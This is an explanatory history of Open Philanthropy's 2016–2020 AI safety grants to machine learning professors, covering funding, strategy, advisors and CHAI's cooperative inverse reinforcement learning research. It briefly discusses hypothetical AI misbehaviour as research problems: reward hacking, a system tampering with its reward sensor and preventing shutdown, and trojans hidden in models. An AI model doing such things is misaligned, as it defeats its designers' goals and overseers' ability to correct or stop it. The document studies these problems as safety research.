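# Open Philanthropy's first grants to machine learning professors for AI safety research, 2016 to 2020

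## Why a foundation turned to machine learning professors in 2015 and 2016

Between August 2016 and the end of 2020, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave multi-year grants for AI safety research to machine learning professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Montreal and a few other universities. The main grants came to about $13 million. AI safety research is technical work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from goals or behaviour their designers did not intend. AI alignment is the part of this research that tries to make a system pursue what its designers or users intend. In 2015, few people in university computer science departments worked on AI safety.

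### The funder

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), so it made its earliest grants to professors while still a joint project. It took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

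Open Philanthropy recommended most of its grants rather than paying them itself. Its employees investigate a possible grant and recommend it, and then Good Ventures, or another entity such as a donor-advised fund, awards the money, as Open Philanthropy explains in *Governance*. Good Ventures has no full-time staff and relies on outside research to decide where its money goes. Under the "50/40/10 rule" in Open Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10% at their own discretion, subject to basic checks.

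### What a grant to a professor buys

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The researcher chooses a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training algorithm changes those numbers until the model's outputs fit the data. In deep learning, the model is a neural network with many layers. In supervised learning, the data includes correct answers, such as labels for photographs. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") takes actions, receives a numerical score from a reward function instead of correct answers, and learns whatever behaviour brings the highest total score over time.

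A funder who backs a university machine learning professor is largely paying for years of young researchers' work, along with the professor's judgement and reputation. The professor chooses the lab's broad direction, raises money and supervises, while doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate) write most of the code and run most of the experiments. A grant typically covers some of the professor's time, the students' stipends and tuition, the postdocs' salaries and some computing, and the university keeps a share for overhead. Open Philanthropy's staff said in 2017 that $60,000 a year was less than they would expect a single graduate student to cost.

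### A small field with few machine learning researchers

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did almost all the work done under the name of AI safety, and together they spent $1.75 million on it, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). MIRI was a non-profit whose research relied on mathematics and formal logic, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked at the Oxford institute. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. These figures cover only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, so they leave out computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as proving software correct, for other reasons. Even so, Open Philanthropy's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*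 also concluded that the problem received very little attention, and that very little of that attention came from people with real expertise in machine learning.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and carried much weight in Open Philanthropy's choices, published a long criticism of MIRI. He had for years assumed that some community of experts had strong arguments against MIRI's worries and was not bothering to make them. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his later account, describes how he abandoned that assumption. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of seeming unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. He also expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Instead, Stuart Russell,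 a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, publicly agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak.

His new explanation was that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise". If he was right, a foundation could not rely on asking experts what to fund. People would first have to develop the expertise, and those with the closest skills were in machine learning labs.

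### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round

The first attempt to draw machine learning professors into AI safety research came from the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation in Boston. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Many AI researchers signed its open letter calling for work on "robust and beneficial" AI, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research. Nearly 300 applicants answered its call for proposals, and it named 37 winning projects on about 1 July, when Fortune (2015) covered the news. The figure in the title of its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, is for the whole programme. The institute awarded about $7 million in this round and kept $4 million for later.

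Among the winners, Bostrom received $1.5 million for a centre on AI strategy. Three teams studied how a machine could learn people's preferences by watching them, and others studied autonomous weapons or the economics of automation. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American association for AI, proposed to study how a system can act cautiously when it encounters something its designers did not anticipate.

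Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's grants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that it did so because these were the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and the staff wanted good applicants to feel that applying had been worth their time. This aim was only partly met. The institute capped university overhead at 15% and told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Several applicants told the staff they were thinking of withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds. The staff suspected that the small budgets were partly why deep learning, by then the most active part of the field, was under-represented among the winners.

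Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed what the staff's involvement had changed. Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher and one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, had sat on the review panel and pressed for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. About eight of the 37 funded projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. After a year, six of the eight seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The institute might have funded some of the eight anyway by trimming other grants, so eight is an upper estimate of how many depended on Open Philanthropy's contribution. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, thought the results justified the money but was less sure they justified his time.

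The same review contains two lessons relevant to any grant to a professor. Grantees found it hard to plan and hire because the institute paid out its "multi-year" grants as a series of one-year grants. The staff had also become more worried about researchers who used the vocabulary of AI safety in their proposals but carried on with what they would have done anyway. This second problem is hard to avoid because a professor already has a research programme and can easily describe it in a funder's terms.

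### Karnofsky's case in May 2016

By then Open Philanthropy had decided to do more than add money to another organisation's funding round. In the spring of 2016, Karnofsky announced in the post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority for the year, mainly in terms of senior staff time. He based his case on importance, neglectedness and tractability, the three criteria Open Philanthropy applied to every cause.

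The case for the cause's importance rested on transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky put the chance of it within 20 years at 10% or more. He called that estimate moderately robust and said he was highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. Such a technology could do enormous damage through misuse or an accident. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but the stakes were so large that even a small probability made this cause more important than the others he had examined.

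In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) based the 10% estimate mostly on long discussions with Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three early-career researchers who were also close friends of his. With three others, they had listed the kinds of reasoning that AI still could not reproduce, and none of the items clearly required a long series of breakthroughs. The list was not public, and Karnofsky conceded that a reader who had not heard the discussions had no strong reason to be persuaded. He also cited deep learning's recent progress. In the ImageNet image-recognition contest, the best program's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. A survey of AI researchers had produced a figure similar to his, but he gave it little weight because the respondents had probably answered without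 much thought.

On neglectedness, Karnofsky granted that AI research as a whole had plenty of money. But little of it went to reducing risks, and Musk, the one large private donor, had turned his attention to the new company OpenAI. Karnofsky wanted to see "leading researchers in AI and machine learning play leading roles" in thinking about the risks, and he believed their field gave them little incentive to do so. This was the most direct argument for funding professors, since a respected professor who takes up a topic makes it safer for students to do the same.

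Tractability had long been his main reservation. If transformative AI was many decades away, the methods of 2016 would probably be obsolete by the time it arrived, and safety research on them would be wasted. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Present methods were much more likely to matter in the scenario he cared most about, where the technology arrived within 20 years. Conversations about specific open problems had also convinced him that there was useful work to do whatever the date. Even if the research proved useless, he argued, the money would have increased the number of technically strong people who had thought about the risks. Funders call this field-building. It makes the case for the grants stronger but harder to test, because a funded paper that leads nowhere does not count against it. The case would be weakened if students moved to other subjects once the money stopped.

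Before publishing, Open Philanthropy had requested 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not already know well, and had sought out sceptics. It got 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior people at private labs. Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and most of the others seemed broadly supportive. This is weak evidence, because most of them had not given the subject much time and a few prominent researchers whom he suspected of being highly sceptical had declined to talk.

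He listed his doubts at the end. Open Philanthropy might be in an echo chamber, with its closest advisors and the effective altruism community (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) confirming one another's views. Planning for a distant and poorly understood technology might be futile. The well-funded AI labs might make the foundation's work unnecessary by covering every useful angle themselves. Catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy to prevent. He also worried that more talk of risk would encourage lurid press coverage, which would lead to premature regulation.

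### The technical problems

Karnofsky named problems that a machine learning researcher could start on, several of them from reinforcement learning. One example was DeepMind's program for Atari games, which learned to play by maximising the score. A far more capable system acting outside a game might tamper with the sensor that reports its reward so that it always reads the maximum, then prevent anyone from switching the system off. This would be a mathematically correct solution, and testing might not reveal it because a weaker system could not find it. A gap between the goal written into a system and the goal its designers had in mind is called objective misspecification. One proposed remedy was inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function the person seems to be pursuing.

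In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented AI safety in a form that suited ordinary academic research. Its authors, who included Steinhardt, came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to describe five problems and sorted them by where the design goes wrong.

Two of the five problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. A cleaning robot rewarded only for speed may knock over a vase on its way (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision ("reward hacking"). A third, scalable oversight, arises when the right objective is impractical to check often. For example, the robot cannot ask the office staff about every object before throwing it out. The last two concern learning. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a robot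 experiment with mopping without trying a wet mop on an electrical socket. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it encounters in use, such as when a robot's habits from an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

None of these problems has an obvious fix. The simplest idea for limiting side effects, for example, is to subtract a penalty for the distance between the world's present state and its starting state. But an agent trained that way would resist every change, including those made by people. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.

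Distribution shift is easier to describe mathematically. A model is trained on one distribution, p₀, and used on another, p\*. If the relation between inputs x and answers y stays the same, so that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x), one can weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x) to estimate how well the model will do in use. When the two distributions are far apart, a few examples get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. Worse for safety, nobody can test whether the relation has stayed the same without correct answers from the new setting, so the model may fail without warning. Amodei and colleagues also pointed to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly on purpose to make a model get them wrong. If the reward function is itself a learned model, an agent that searches hard for high scores may find such errors on its own.

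*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* differed from earlier discussion in tone as much as in content. Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that researchers needed to ground their concerns in real machine learning. Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's research as being at "a more philosophical level" and noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. MIRI's newsletter nonetheless called the paper a very promising research agenda.

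Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He disclosed in the same post that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. The paper therefore did not independently confirm his view that the problems were tractable, and it does little to settle his worry about an echo chamber. But unlike the advisors' private list, it was public, and a professor with no interest in superintelligence could find a thesis topic for a student in it. Two months later Open Philanthropy recommended the first of its large grants to professors, for Russell's new centre at Berkeley.

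## Who received grants, how much, and on what terms

Between August 2016 and December 2020, Open Philanthropy made twelve awards to professors for AI safety research or closely related machine learning. The awards totaled $13.9 million.

| Date | Recipients | University | Amount | Years | Per year | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2016 | Stuart Russell and colleagues | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 | $1,111,110 | Launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
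| Mar 2017 | Percy Liang | Stanford | $25,000 | – | – | Pay for Liang's time while planning a larger grant |
| May 2017 | Percy Liang | Stanford | $1,337,600 | 4 | $334,400 | Research AI safety and alignment with three graduate students |
| Jul 2017 | Yoshua Bengio and colleagues | Montréal | $1,600,000 | 4 | $400,000 | Technical research on risks from advanced AI |
| Jul 2017 | Joelle Pineau, Doina Precup | McGill | $800,000 | 4 | $200,000 | As for Bengio |
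| Oct 2017 | Sergey Levine, Anca Dragan | UC Berkeley | $1,450,016 | 4 | $362,504 | Study how objective misspecification makes robots misbehave |
| Jul 2018 | Dan Boneh, Florian Tramèr | Stanford | $100,000 | – | – | Research the security of machine learning |
| Nov 2018 | Pieter Abbeel, Aviv Tamar | UC Berkeley | $1,145,000 | 3 | $381,667 | Use generative models (which produce new data resembling their training data) to make systems more robust and easier to interpret |
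| Nov 2019 | Russell's centre | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | 2 | $100,000 | Support graduate students and postdocs |
| Dec 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt | UC Berkeley | $1,111,000 | 3 | $370,333 | Fund students to work on robustness, learning human values and combining people's preferences |
| Jan 2020 | Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | $6,500 | – | – | Pay speakers' travel to an AI safety seminar |
| Mar 2020 | Jared Kaplan, Brice Ménard | Johns Hopkins | $55,000 | – | – | Begin research on the principles behind neural network training and performance |
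| Dec 2020 | Chris Maddison | Toronto | $520,000 | 4 | $130,000 | Understand, predict and control machine learning systems |
| **Total** | | | **$13,905,666** | | | |

The two rows for July 2017 are parts of a single $2.4 million grant. The yearly figures assume each lab spent its money evenly. Without the awards to Boneh and Tramèr, Sadigh, Kaplan and Ménard, and Maddison, the total is $13.2 million.

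### Where the money went

The programme was meant to establish AI safety across machine learning, but Berkeley received $9.5 million, or 68% of the total. The Montreal universities received 17% and Stanford 11%. Russell's centre at Berkeley alone received 41% of the total, most of it from the award that the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced on 29 August 2016. Not all of that money was for Berkeley researchers, since four of the seven collaborators whom Open Philanthropy (2016) listed were at Cornell and Michigan.

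By the end of 2017 Open Philanthropy had made 77% of the awards by value. New awards then fell to about $1.2 million in 2018, $1.3 million in 2019 and $0.6 million in 2020. This did not cut the labs' funding, because the earlier multi-year grants were still running. By the end of 2018 those grants were worth about $2.8 million a year, or roughly two-fifths of what AI Impacts estimated the whole field had spent in 2016. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy started a fellowship for doctoral students. According to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant of 2018 launched a policy centre at Georgetown University.

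The small awards had more modest purposes. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 to Boneh and his doctoral student Tramèr, reasoning that security research examines how a model performs in the worst case, and that more money for subjects close to AI safety would move the field in a good direction. It called the gift "a small nudge". The grant described in *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar* (2020) covered only travel for visiting speakers. The $55,000 for Kaplan and Ménard, which Good Ventures dates to March 2020, paid for what Open Philanthropy described as initial research. Open Philanthropy also gave Stanford $6,771 for a conference workshop on machine learning and computer security. The table omits that grant because it did not support a particular professor's work.

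A larger omission is the money that supported Russell's centre through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate charity that hires people and buys services for academic groups. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890 in 2017 because universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. It added $250,000 in January 2019 for machine learning engineers. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* (2019) explains that professors and students had suggested the centre could get more done with engineers' help. Good Ventures lists a further $705,000 over two years. Some of this $1.36 million paid for BERI's own staff, but adding all of it would bring support for Russell's centre to about $7.1 million.

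Open Philanthropy spent about $40 million on AI risk in 2017, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, and $30 million of that went to OpenAI, then a non-profit. That one grant was nearly six times the $5.2 million the professors received that year, and more than twice what they received in all five years.

Professors received less than OpenAI partly because some of them could use only small amounts. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the Montreal groups the full yearly amounts that they said they could spend productively on safety research. Russell, however, received less than he said he could use. He estimated that his centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, but his grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy also had a different aim in funding OpenAI. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI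 risk, described that grant as an active partnership in which the two organisations would pool their talents, so its size is a poor guide to how Open Philanthropy valued academic research.

### Why build a field

In a talk about Open Philanthropy's strategy, Dewey (2017) said he thought the surprise arrival of transformative AI would be much more likely to go well if researchers in established fields had already spent years working on its risks and criticising one another's work. Open Philanthropy therefore planned to make those fields larger and better.

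Dewey also had a practical reason to aim for growth in the field. A funder can track growth, but cannot rerun the arrival of transformative AI to find out which grants helped. He admitted that growth might be the wrong target. It is also hard to tell whether the grants caused any growth, because machine learning was expanding quickly in these years and safety research could have expanded with it even without Open Philanthropy's funding.

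Open Philanthropy funded machine learning professors because their departments already had people with the skills for technical safety work. By contrast, Dewey said that Open Philanthropy did not know how to build a field to study how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI, because no academic discipline already contained the right people. Machine learning departments still needed professors able to take on students, students who wanted to work on safety, and workshops where they could meet and publish. These depend on each other, since few students will choose a subject that no professor supervises, and few professors will organise a workshop that nobody would attend. Grants can fund several of these at once. Open Philanthropy had also held a workshop for grantees and possible grantees, and Dewey was pleased with how quickly the academics took up the problems.

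He named two research priorities, reward learning and reliability. Reward learning aims to have a system learn what people want by interacting with them, because most of what people care about is hard to measure. Ideally the system would also act cautiously when it was unsure and the stakes were high. Reliability means that a system keeps working as intended under distribution shift. Russell, Levine and Dragan planned to work mainly on objectives and rewards. Boneh and Tramèr planned to work mainly on reliability, as did Abbeel and Tamar. Liang's plan covered some of each.

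Open Philanthropy gave three goals for its grant to Liang: "building a pipeline for younger researchers", making progress on technical problems, and further establishing AI safety as a field. It gave almost identically worded goals for its grants to Levine and Dragan. Dewey wrote in 2017 that he expected most of the value of the technical grants to come from increasing the number of people with deep knowledge of both machine learning and its risks.

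The later awards fit that expectation, since they largely fund young researchers. Abbeel and Tamar's award let them pay doctoral students and summer undergraduates (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*). Good Ventures describes Steinhardt's award as money for students (*UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*) and the supplement to Russell's centre in similar terms (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*). Maddison's award was for three students and a postdoc (Good Ventures, *University of Toronto — Machine Learning Research*, 2020).

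### Close contact and open agendas

Dewey called these grants "relationship-based". He said Open Philanthropy's interests were somewhat unusual and hard to communicate, so staff had to spend time with professors and their students to work out which projects would be most useful. Long conversations also make it harder for a researcher to relabel existing work as AI safety. These conversations took a great deal of staff time, though, and Dewey thought staff time limited this kind of funding more than money did.

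Grant investigations also took up the professor's time, which a planning grant pays for. In March 2017, Liang received $25,000 so that he could take a serious part in Open Philanthropy's investigation of whether to fund his group, as Good Ventures explains. The main grant, about 50 times as large, followed in May, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017). Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors reviewed his proposal. Both recommended the grant, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts of it.

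Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the agenda, with about three graduate students. Levine and Dragan each planned to give about 20% of their time, with four students between them, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017). The grants came to roughly $111,000 a year per student at Stanford and $91,000 at Berkeley, including any money spent on the professors' time, computing and overhead. Liang's award was about seven times the average in the Future of Life Institute's round, and it covered four years, long enough for a professor to promise a new student several years of support.

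Open Philanthropy left the professors free to choose and change their projects. It asked Liang to describe the problems he wanted to work on, and he proposed to start with some of the following:

- defending models against deliberate attacks
- verifying that machine learning software does what its authors intended
- building models that recognise when they do not know the answer
- using ordinary language to tell a system what its goals are

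Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems and approaches were most promising, but chose to let him, its advisors and other grantees debate this over the following years rather than settle it in advance. It noted that Dewey had doubted the value of one line of research until Liang persuaded him. Bengio had similar freedom, despite the advisors' reservations about parts of his plan, and Levine and Dragan could adjust their focus as they went.

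Letting professors change topics makes sense in a young field where the funder may be wrong. It also makes failure harder to recognise, because there is no fixed goal to judge the work against. Open Philanthropy relied on conversations to manage that risk. It planned a detailed check-in with Liang about every six months, with informal talks as often as monthly. For Bengio, it planned a check-in after six months and then one a year, and promised to publish notes if a conversation warranted them.

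Open Philanthropy's main leverage over grantees was its decision whether to renew a grant. Liang's renewal would depend on the advisors' opinion of his work, on his next steps and on how well his group had brought students into the field. Bengio would probably lose his funding if he spent half or more of it on directions that Open Philanthropy did not find promising. Outsiders cannot easily check these judgements by the funder and its advisors. Karnofsky reported that staff had completed an internal review of the AI grants in 2017 and might summarise it publicly, but his account of the following year mentions no summary.

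### Does training students help if transformative AI comes soon?

Dewey stood by Karnofsky's estimate that transformative AI might come within 20 years, by 2036. He said that a major test for any grant was whether it would be useful if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly anything a human can) arrived within about that time. Building an academic field is slow, so Open Philanthropy's methods appeared to conflict with this priority. Dewey answered that doctoral students in machine learning already had many of the necessary skills, so getting them to work on the problems immediately was among the best ways to have experts ready in time.

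Dewey's argument holds for most of the period he had in mind. An American doctorate usually takes five or six years, so a student who began in the autumn of 2017 would have finished in 2022 or 2023, at least 13 years before Dewey's date, and would already have been publishing for some time. The argument fails for the earliest years. If transformative AI had been five years away, the same student would have been of little use, and there would also have been the least time to find another solution.

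A few researchers advanced about as quickly as the argument requires. Tramèr was a doctoral student when Open Philanthropy supported his work in 2018. By November 2023 he was an assistant professor, and Longterm Wiki's *ETH Zurich Foundation (USA) — Machine Learning Research Support* (2023) lists a grant for him and a doctoral student to run a competition on detecting trojans, which are harmful behaviours hidden in a model. Maddison had held one of Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowships and was leading his own group by the end of 2020. Steinhardt was an early-career researcher in 2016 and a Berkeley professor in 2019.

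Open Philanthropy picked Tramèr because he was already doing excellent work on security, and Steinhardt was advising it on AI safety before it funded him. Dewey's argument depends on the grants attracting students who would otherwise have worked on something else, and on those students staying with the subject after the money ends. These three careers show that a student can become a supervisor within a few years, but not that the grants recruited anyone.

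Dewey also claimed that this was among the best methods available. The alternative was to pay people who were already trained, such as researchers at OpenAI or MIRI, who could start immediately. Dewey did not compare the two in any detail in the talk, and Open Philanthropy funded both. Students who enter academic jobs have one advantage, which is that they can go on to train others. That advantage grows with time, so it matters least in the scenarios with short timelines that Dewey wanted to prepare for.

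### Who advised the funder

The advisors helped judge the proposals and would help decide on renewals, so it matters who they were. The question came up publicly in 2017, after Dewey posted his assessment of MIRI's mathematical work on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought that even if this work reached maturity, it had about a 10% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI. He considered training systems on human examples and feedback more promising, an idea he took largely from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher and one of the technical advisors.

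Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had long written about AI risk, worried in the comments that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had examined it. Another reader suggested that an approach so close to ordinary machine learning might fail for reasons that everyone trained in machine learning would overlook. A commenter pointed out that all four advisors on the MIRI grant (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. For the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy did not seem to have sought out advisors likely to be critical, and Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI.

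One participant replied that it was hard to think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its research better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach. The same person noted that Open Philanthropy regularly consulted MIRI's staff, but conceded that Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the OpenAI grant did not reflect well on it. The critic then named eight other people who knew MIRI's kind of research. Open Philanthropy had looked beyond the four advisors when it asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI's papers. That addresses the complaint that it consulted too few people better than the complaint that they shared an outlook, because the reviewers were also computer scientists.

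This criticism is weaker for the grants to professors. Judging a machine learning proposal takes knowledge of machine learning, and no rival school was competing for Liang's or Bengio's money. The advisors also disagreed with each other about Liang's proposal, and their doubts about Bengio's did not stop his grant. But the worry about a shared blind spot still applies. People trained in machine learning were judging whether academic machine learning was a good way to make AI safe, and they were likely to find it plausible. A sceptic from another tradition might have asked whether such work would still matter for far more capable systems.

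The conflict of interest applies to one grant, the $1,111,000 that Steinhardt, one of the four advisors, received in December 2019. He was well qualified, and a foundation would naturally fund an advisor it trusts on AI safety. But his grant is weaker evidence than Bengio's that the programme was drawing new people into the subject.

### Tying a paper to a grant

The terms were so loose that it is difficult to say which papers the grants funded. Liang, Levine and Dragan kept about four-fifths of their time for other things. Open Philanthropy noted that when Russell's centre opened, he already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Dragan and Abbeel belonged to Russell's centre and also had grants of their own, so even when they thanked Open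 Philanthropy in a paper, the money could have come from the centre's grant or from their own.

From here on, a paper is an acknowledged output if its acknowledgements name Open Philanthropy. This is good evidence that the money supported at least one author, but it does not prove that the grant paid for most of the work or that the paper would not exist without it. A paper without such an acknowledgement is a probable output if it addresses the grant's stated topic, dates from the grant period or soon after, and has at least one author whom the grant supported. Other papers from the same lab help to explain the professor's research but are not evidence of what the grant achieved.

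## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, from August 2016

The largest of the first grants, $5,555,550 over five years, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell. Seven other professors joined him as co-investigators or collaborators. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in computer science and Tom Griffiths in psychology were at Berkeley. The other four were computer scientists, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan.

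Open Philanthropy listed several topics the centre might study, all concerning human values. One was how a machine could infer what people want from several sources at once, such as text and video. Another was how to handle goals that include words nobody has fully defined, such as "health" or "death". It also listed how human values fit together when people are inconsistent and can only think so far ahead, and how to make trade-offs between different people.

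### Why fund a centre

Open Philanthropy expected a centre to make it easier for newcomers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it. Researchers who already cared about the subject could give it more time, and a well-funded centre at a major university would help establish AI safety as part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy was also studying how academic fields grow, and its impression so far was that successful philanthropists had very often funded new centres. Russell was another reason for the grant, because the staff knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks that worried them.

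Russell planned to announce a centre only if he had substantial new money, since he had already committed most of his existing funds. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and the decision was months away. Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to give a substantial sum soon, so it made the grant without waiting for that decision. The centre would therefore probably not have opened in 2016 without this grant.

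When the centre launched, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) quoted a statement by Russell that work funded by the Future of Life Institute was "already leading to some surprising new ideas" about safe AI. He hoped the new money would bring in doctoral students and postdocs to take those ideas further.

### The forecast and the centre's growth

Open Philanthropy recorded one numerical forecast with the grant. It gave a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The grant supplied only about $1.1 million a year, so the centre needed about $0.9 million a year from other sources to reach that level of spending. The National Science Foundation award would have added $0.7 million to $1 million a year, bringing the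 total to about $2 million.

The centre spent $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019. The deadline was August 2018, so the forecast probably failed on spending, by about a year. Adding all of the $403,890 that Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in 2017 to help the centre would raise the 2018 figure only to about $1.85 million. The centre had budgeted around $3 million for 2019, so it also grew more slowly than planned.

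Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published its own verdict on the forecast. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports only combined results. By March 2022, the staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them true or false. They usually score a prediction when they consider renewing the grant, and the person who made the prediction usually scores it. Open Philanthropy renewed this grant in 2021, for $11,955,246 over five years, but Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* does not mention the forecast.

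A score would show little in any case, because a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the event happens. Open Philanthropy uses the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so the result would be 0.25 either way. The forecast is more useful as a record of what Open Philanthropy hoped the Center would have after two years. It hoped for a larger budget and a good reputation among Open Philanthropy's advisors, neither of which would show that the research made AI safer.

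The centre became a place to train researchers. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors, lists 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, roughly 25 doctoral students and 5 staff. The centre took about seven interns a year. Its workshop in May 2019 drew 85 people at a cost of about $1,000 each, and 150 attended online in 2020. Open Philanthropy's $200,000 supplement of November 2019 was also for training.

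### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Much of the centre's early research grew out of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper its founders had posted on 9 June 2016, more than two months before the grant. The paper started from two weaknesses of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that infers a person's reward function and adopts it as its own may end up wanting coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare beans are and let the robot try.

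The paper replaces passive watching with a game for two players, a human and a robot. The game starts with a random draw of a reward parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human sees the one drawn. At every step, both see the state of the world, choose actions and observe each other's choice. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and θ. The rules don't require teaching or learning, but the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning because they share a reward.

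In a small example from the paper, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples to paperclips. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she likes staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, they are worth only 1, but a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she cares about both and make 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. With the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, while a human acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

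The usual inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that a demonstrator simply does the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is not always the demonstrator's best strategy, even when the robot expects it. They also compared this kind of demonstration with deliberate teaching on a simulated grid, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The demonstrator that did not account for the robot's learning went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there. The teaching demonstrator visited other valuable areas too, and the robot learned more from it on all three of the paper's measures. Both demonstrators were programs, and the teaching program was built with knowledge of how the robot learned, so the experiment cannot show how well an ordinary person would teach.

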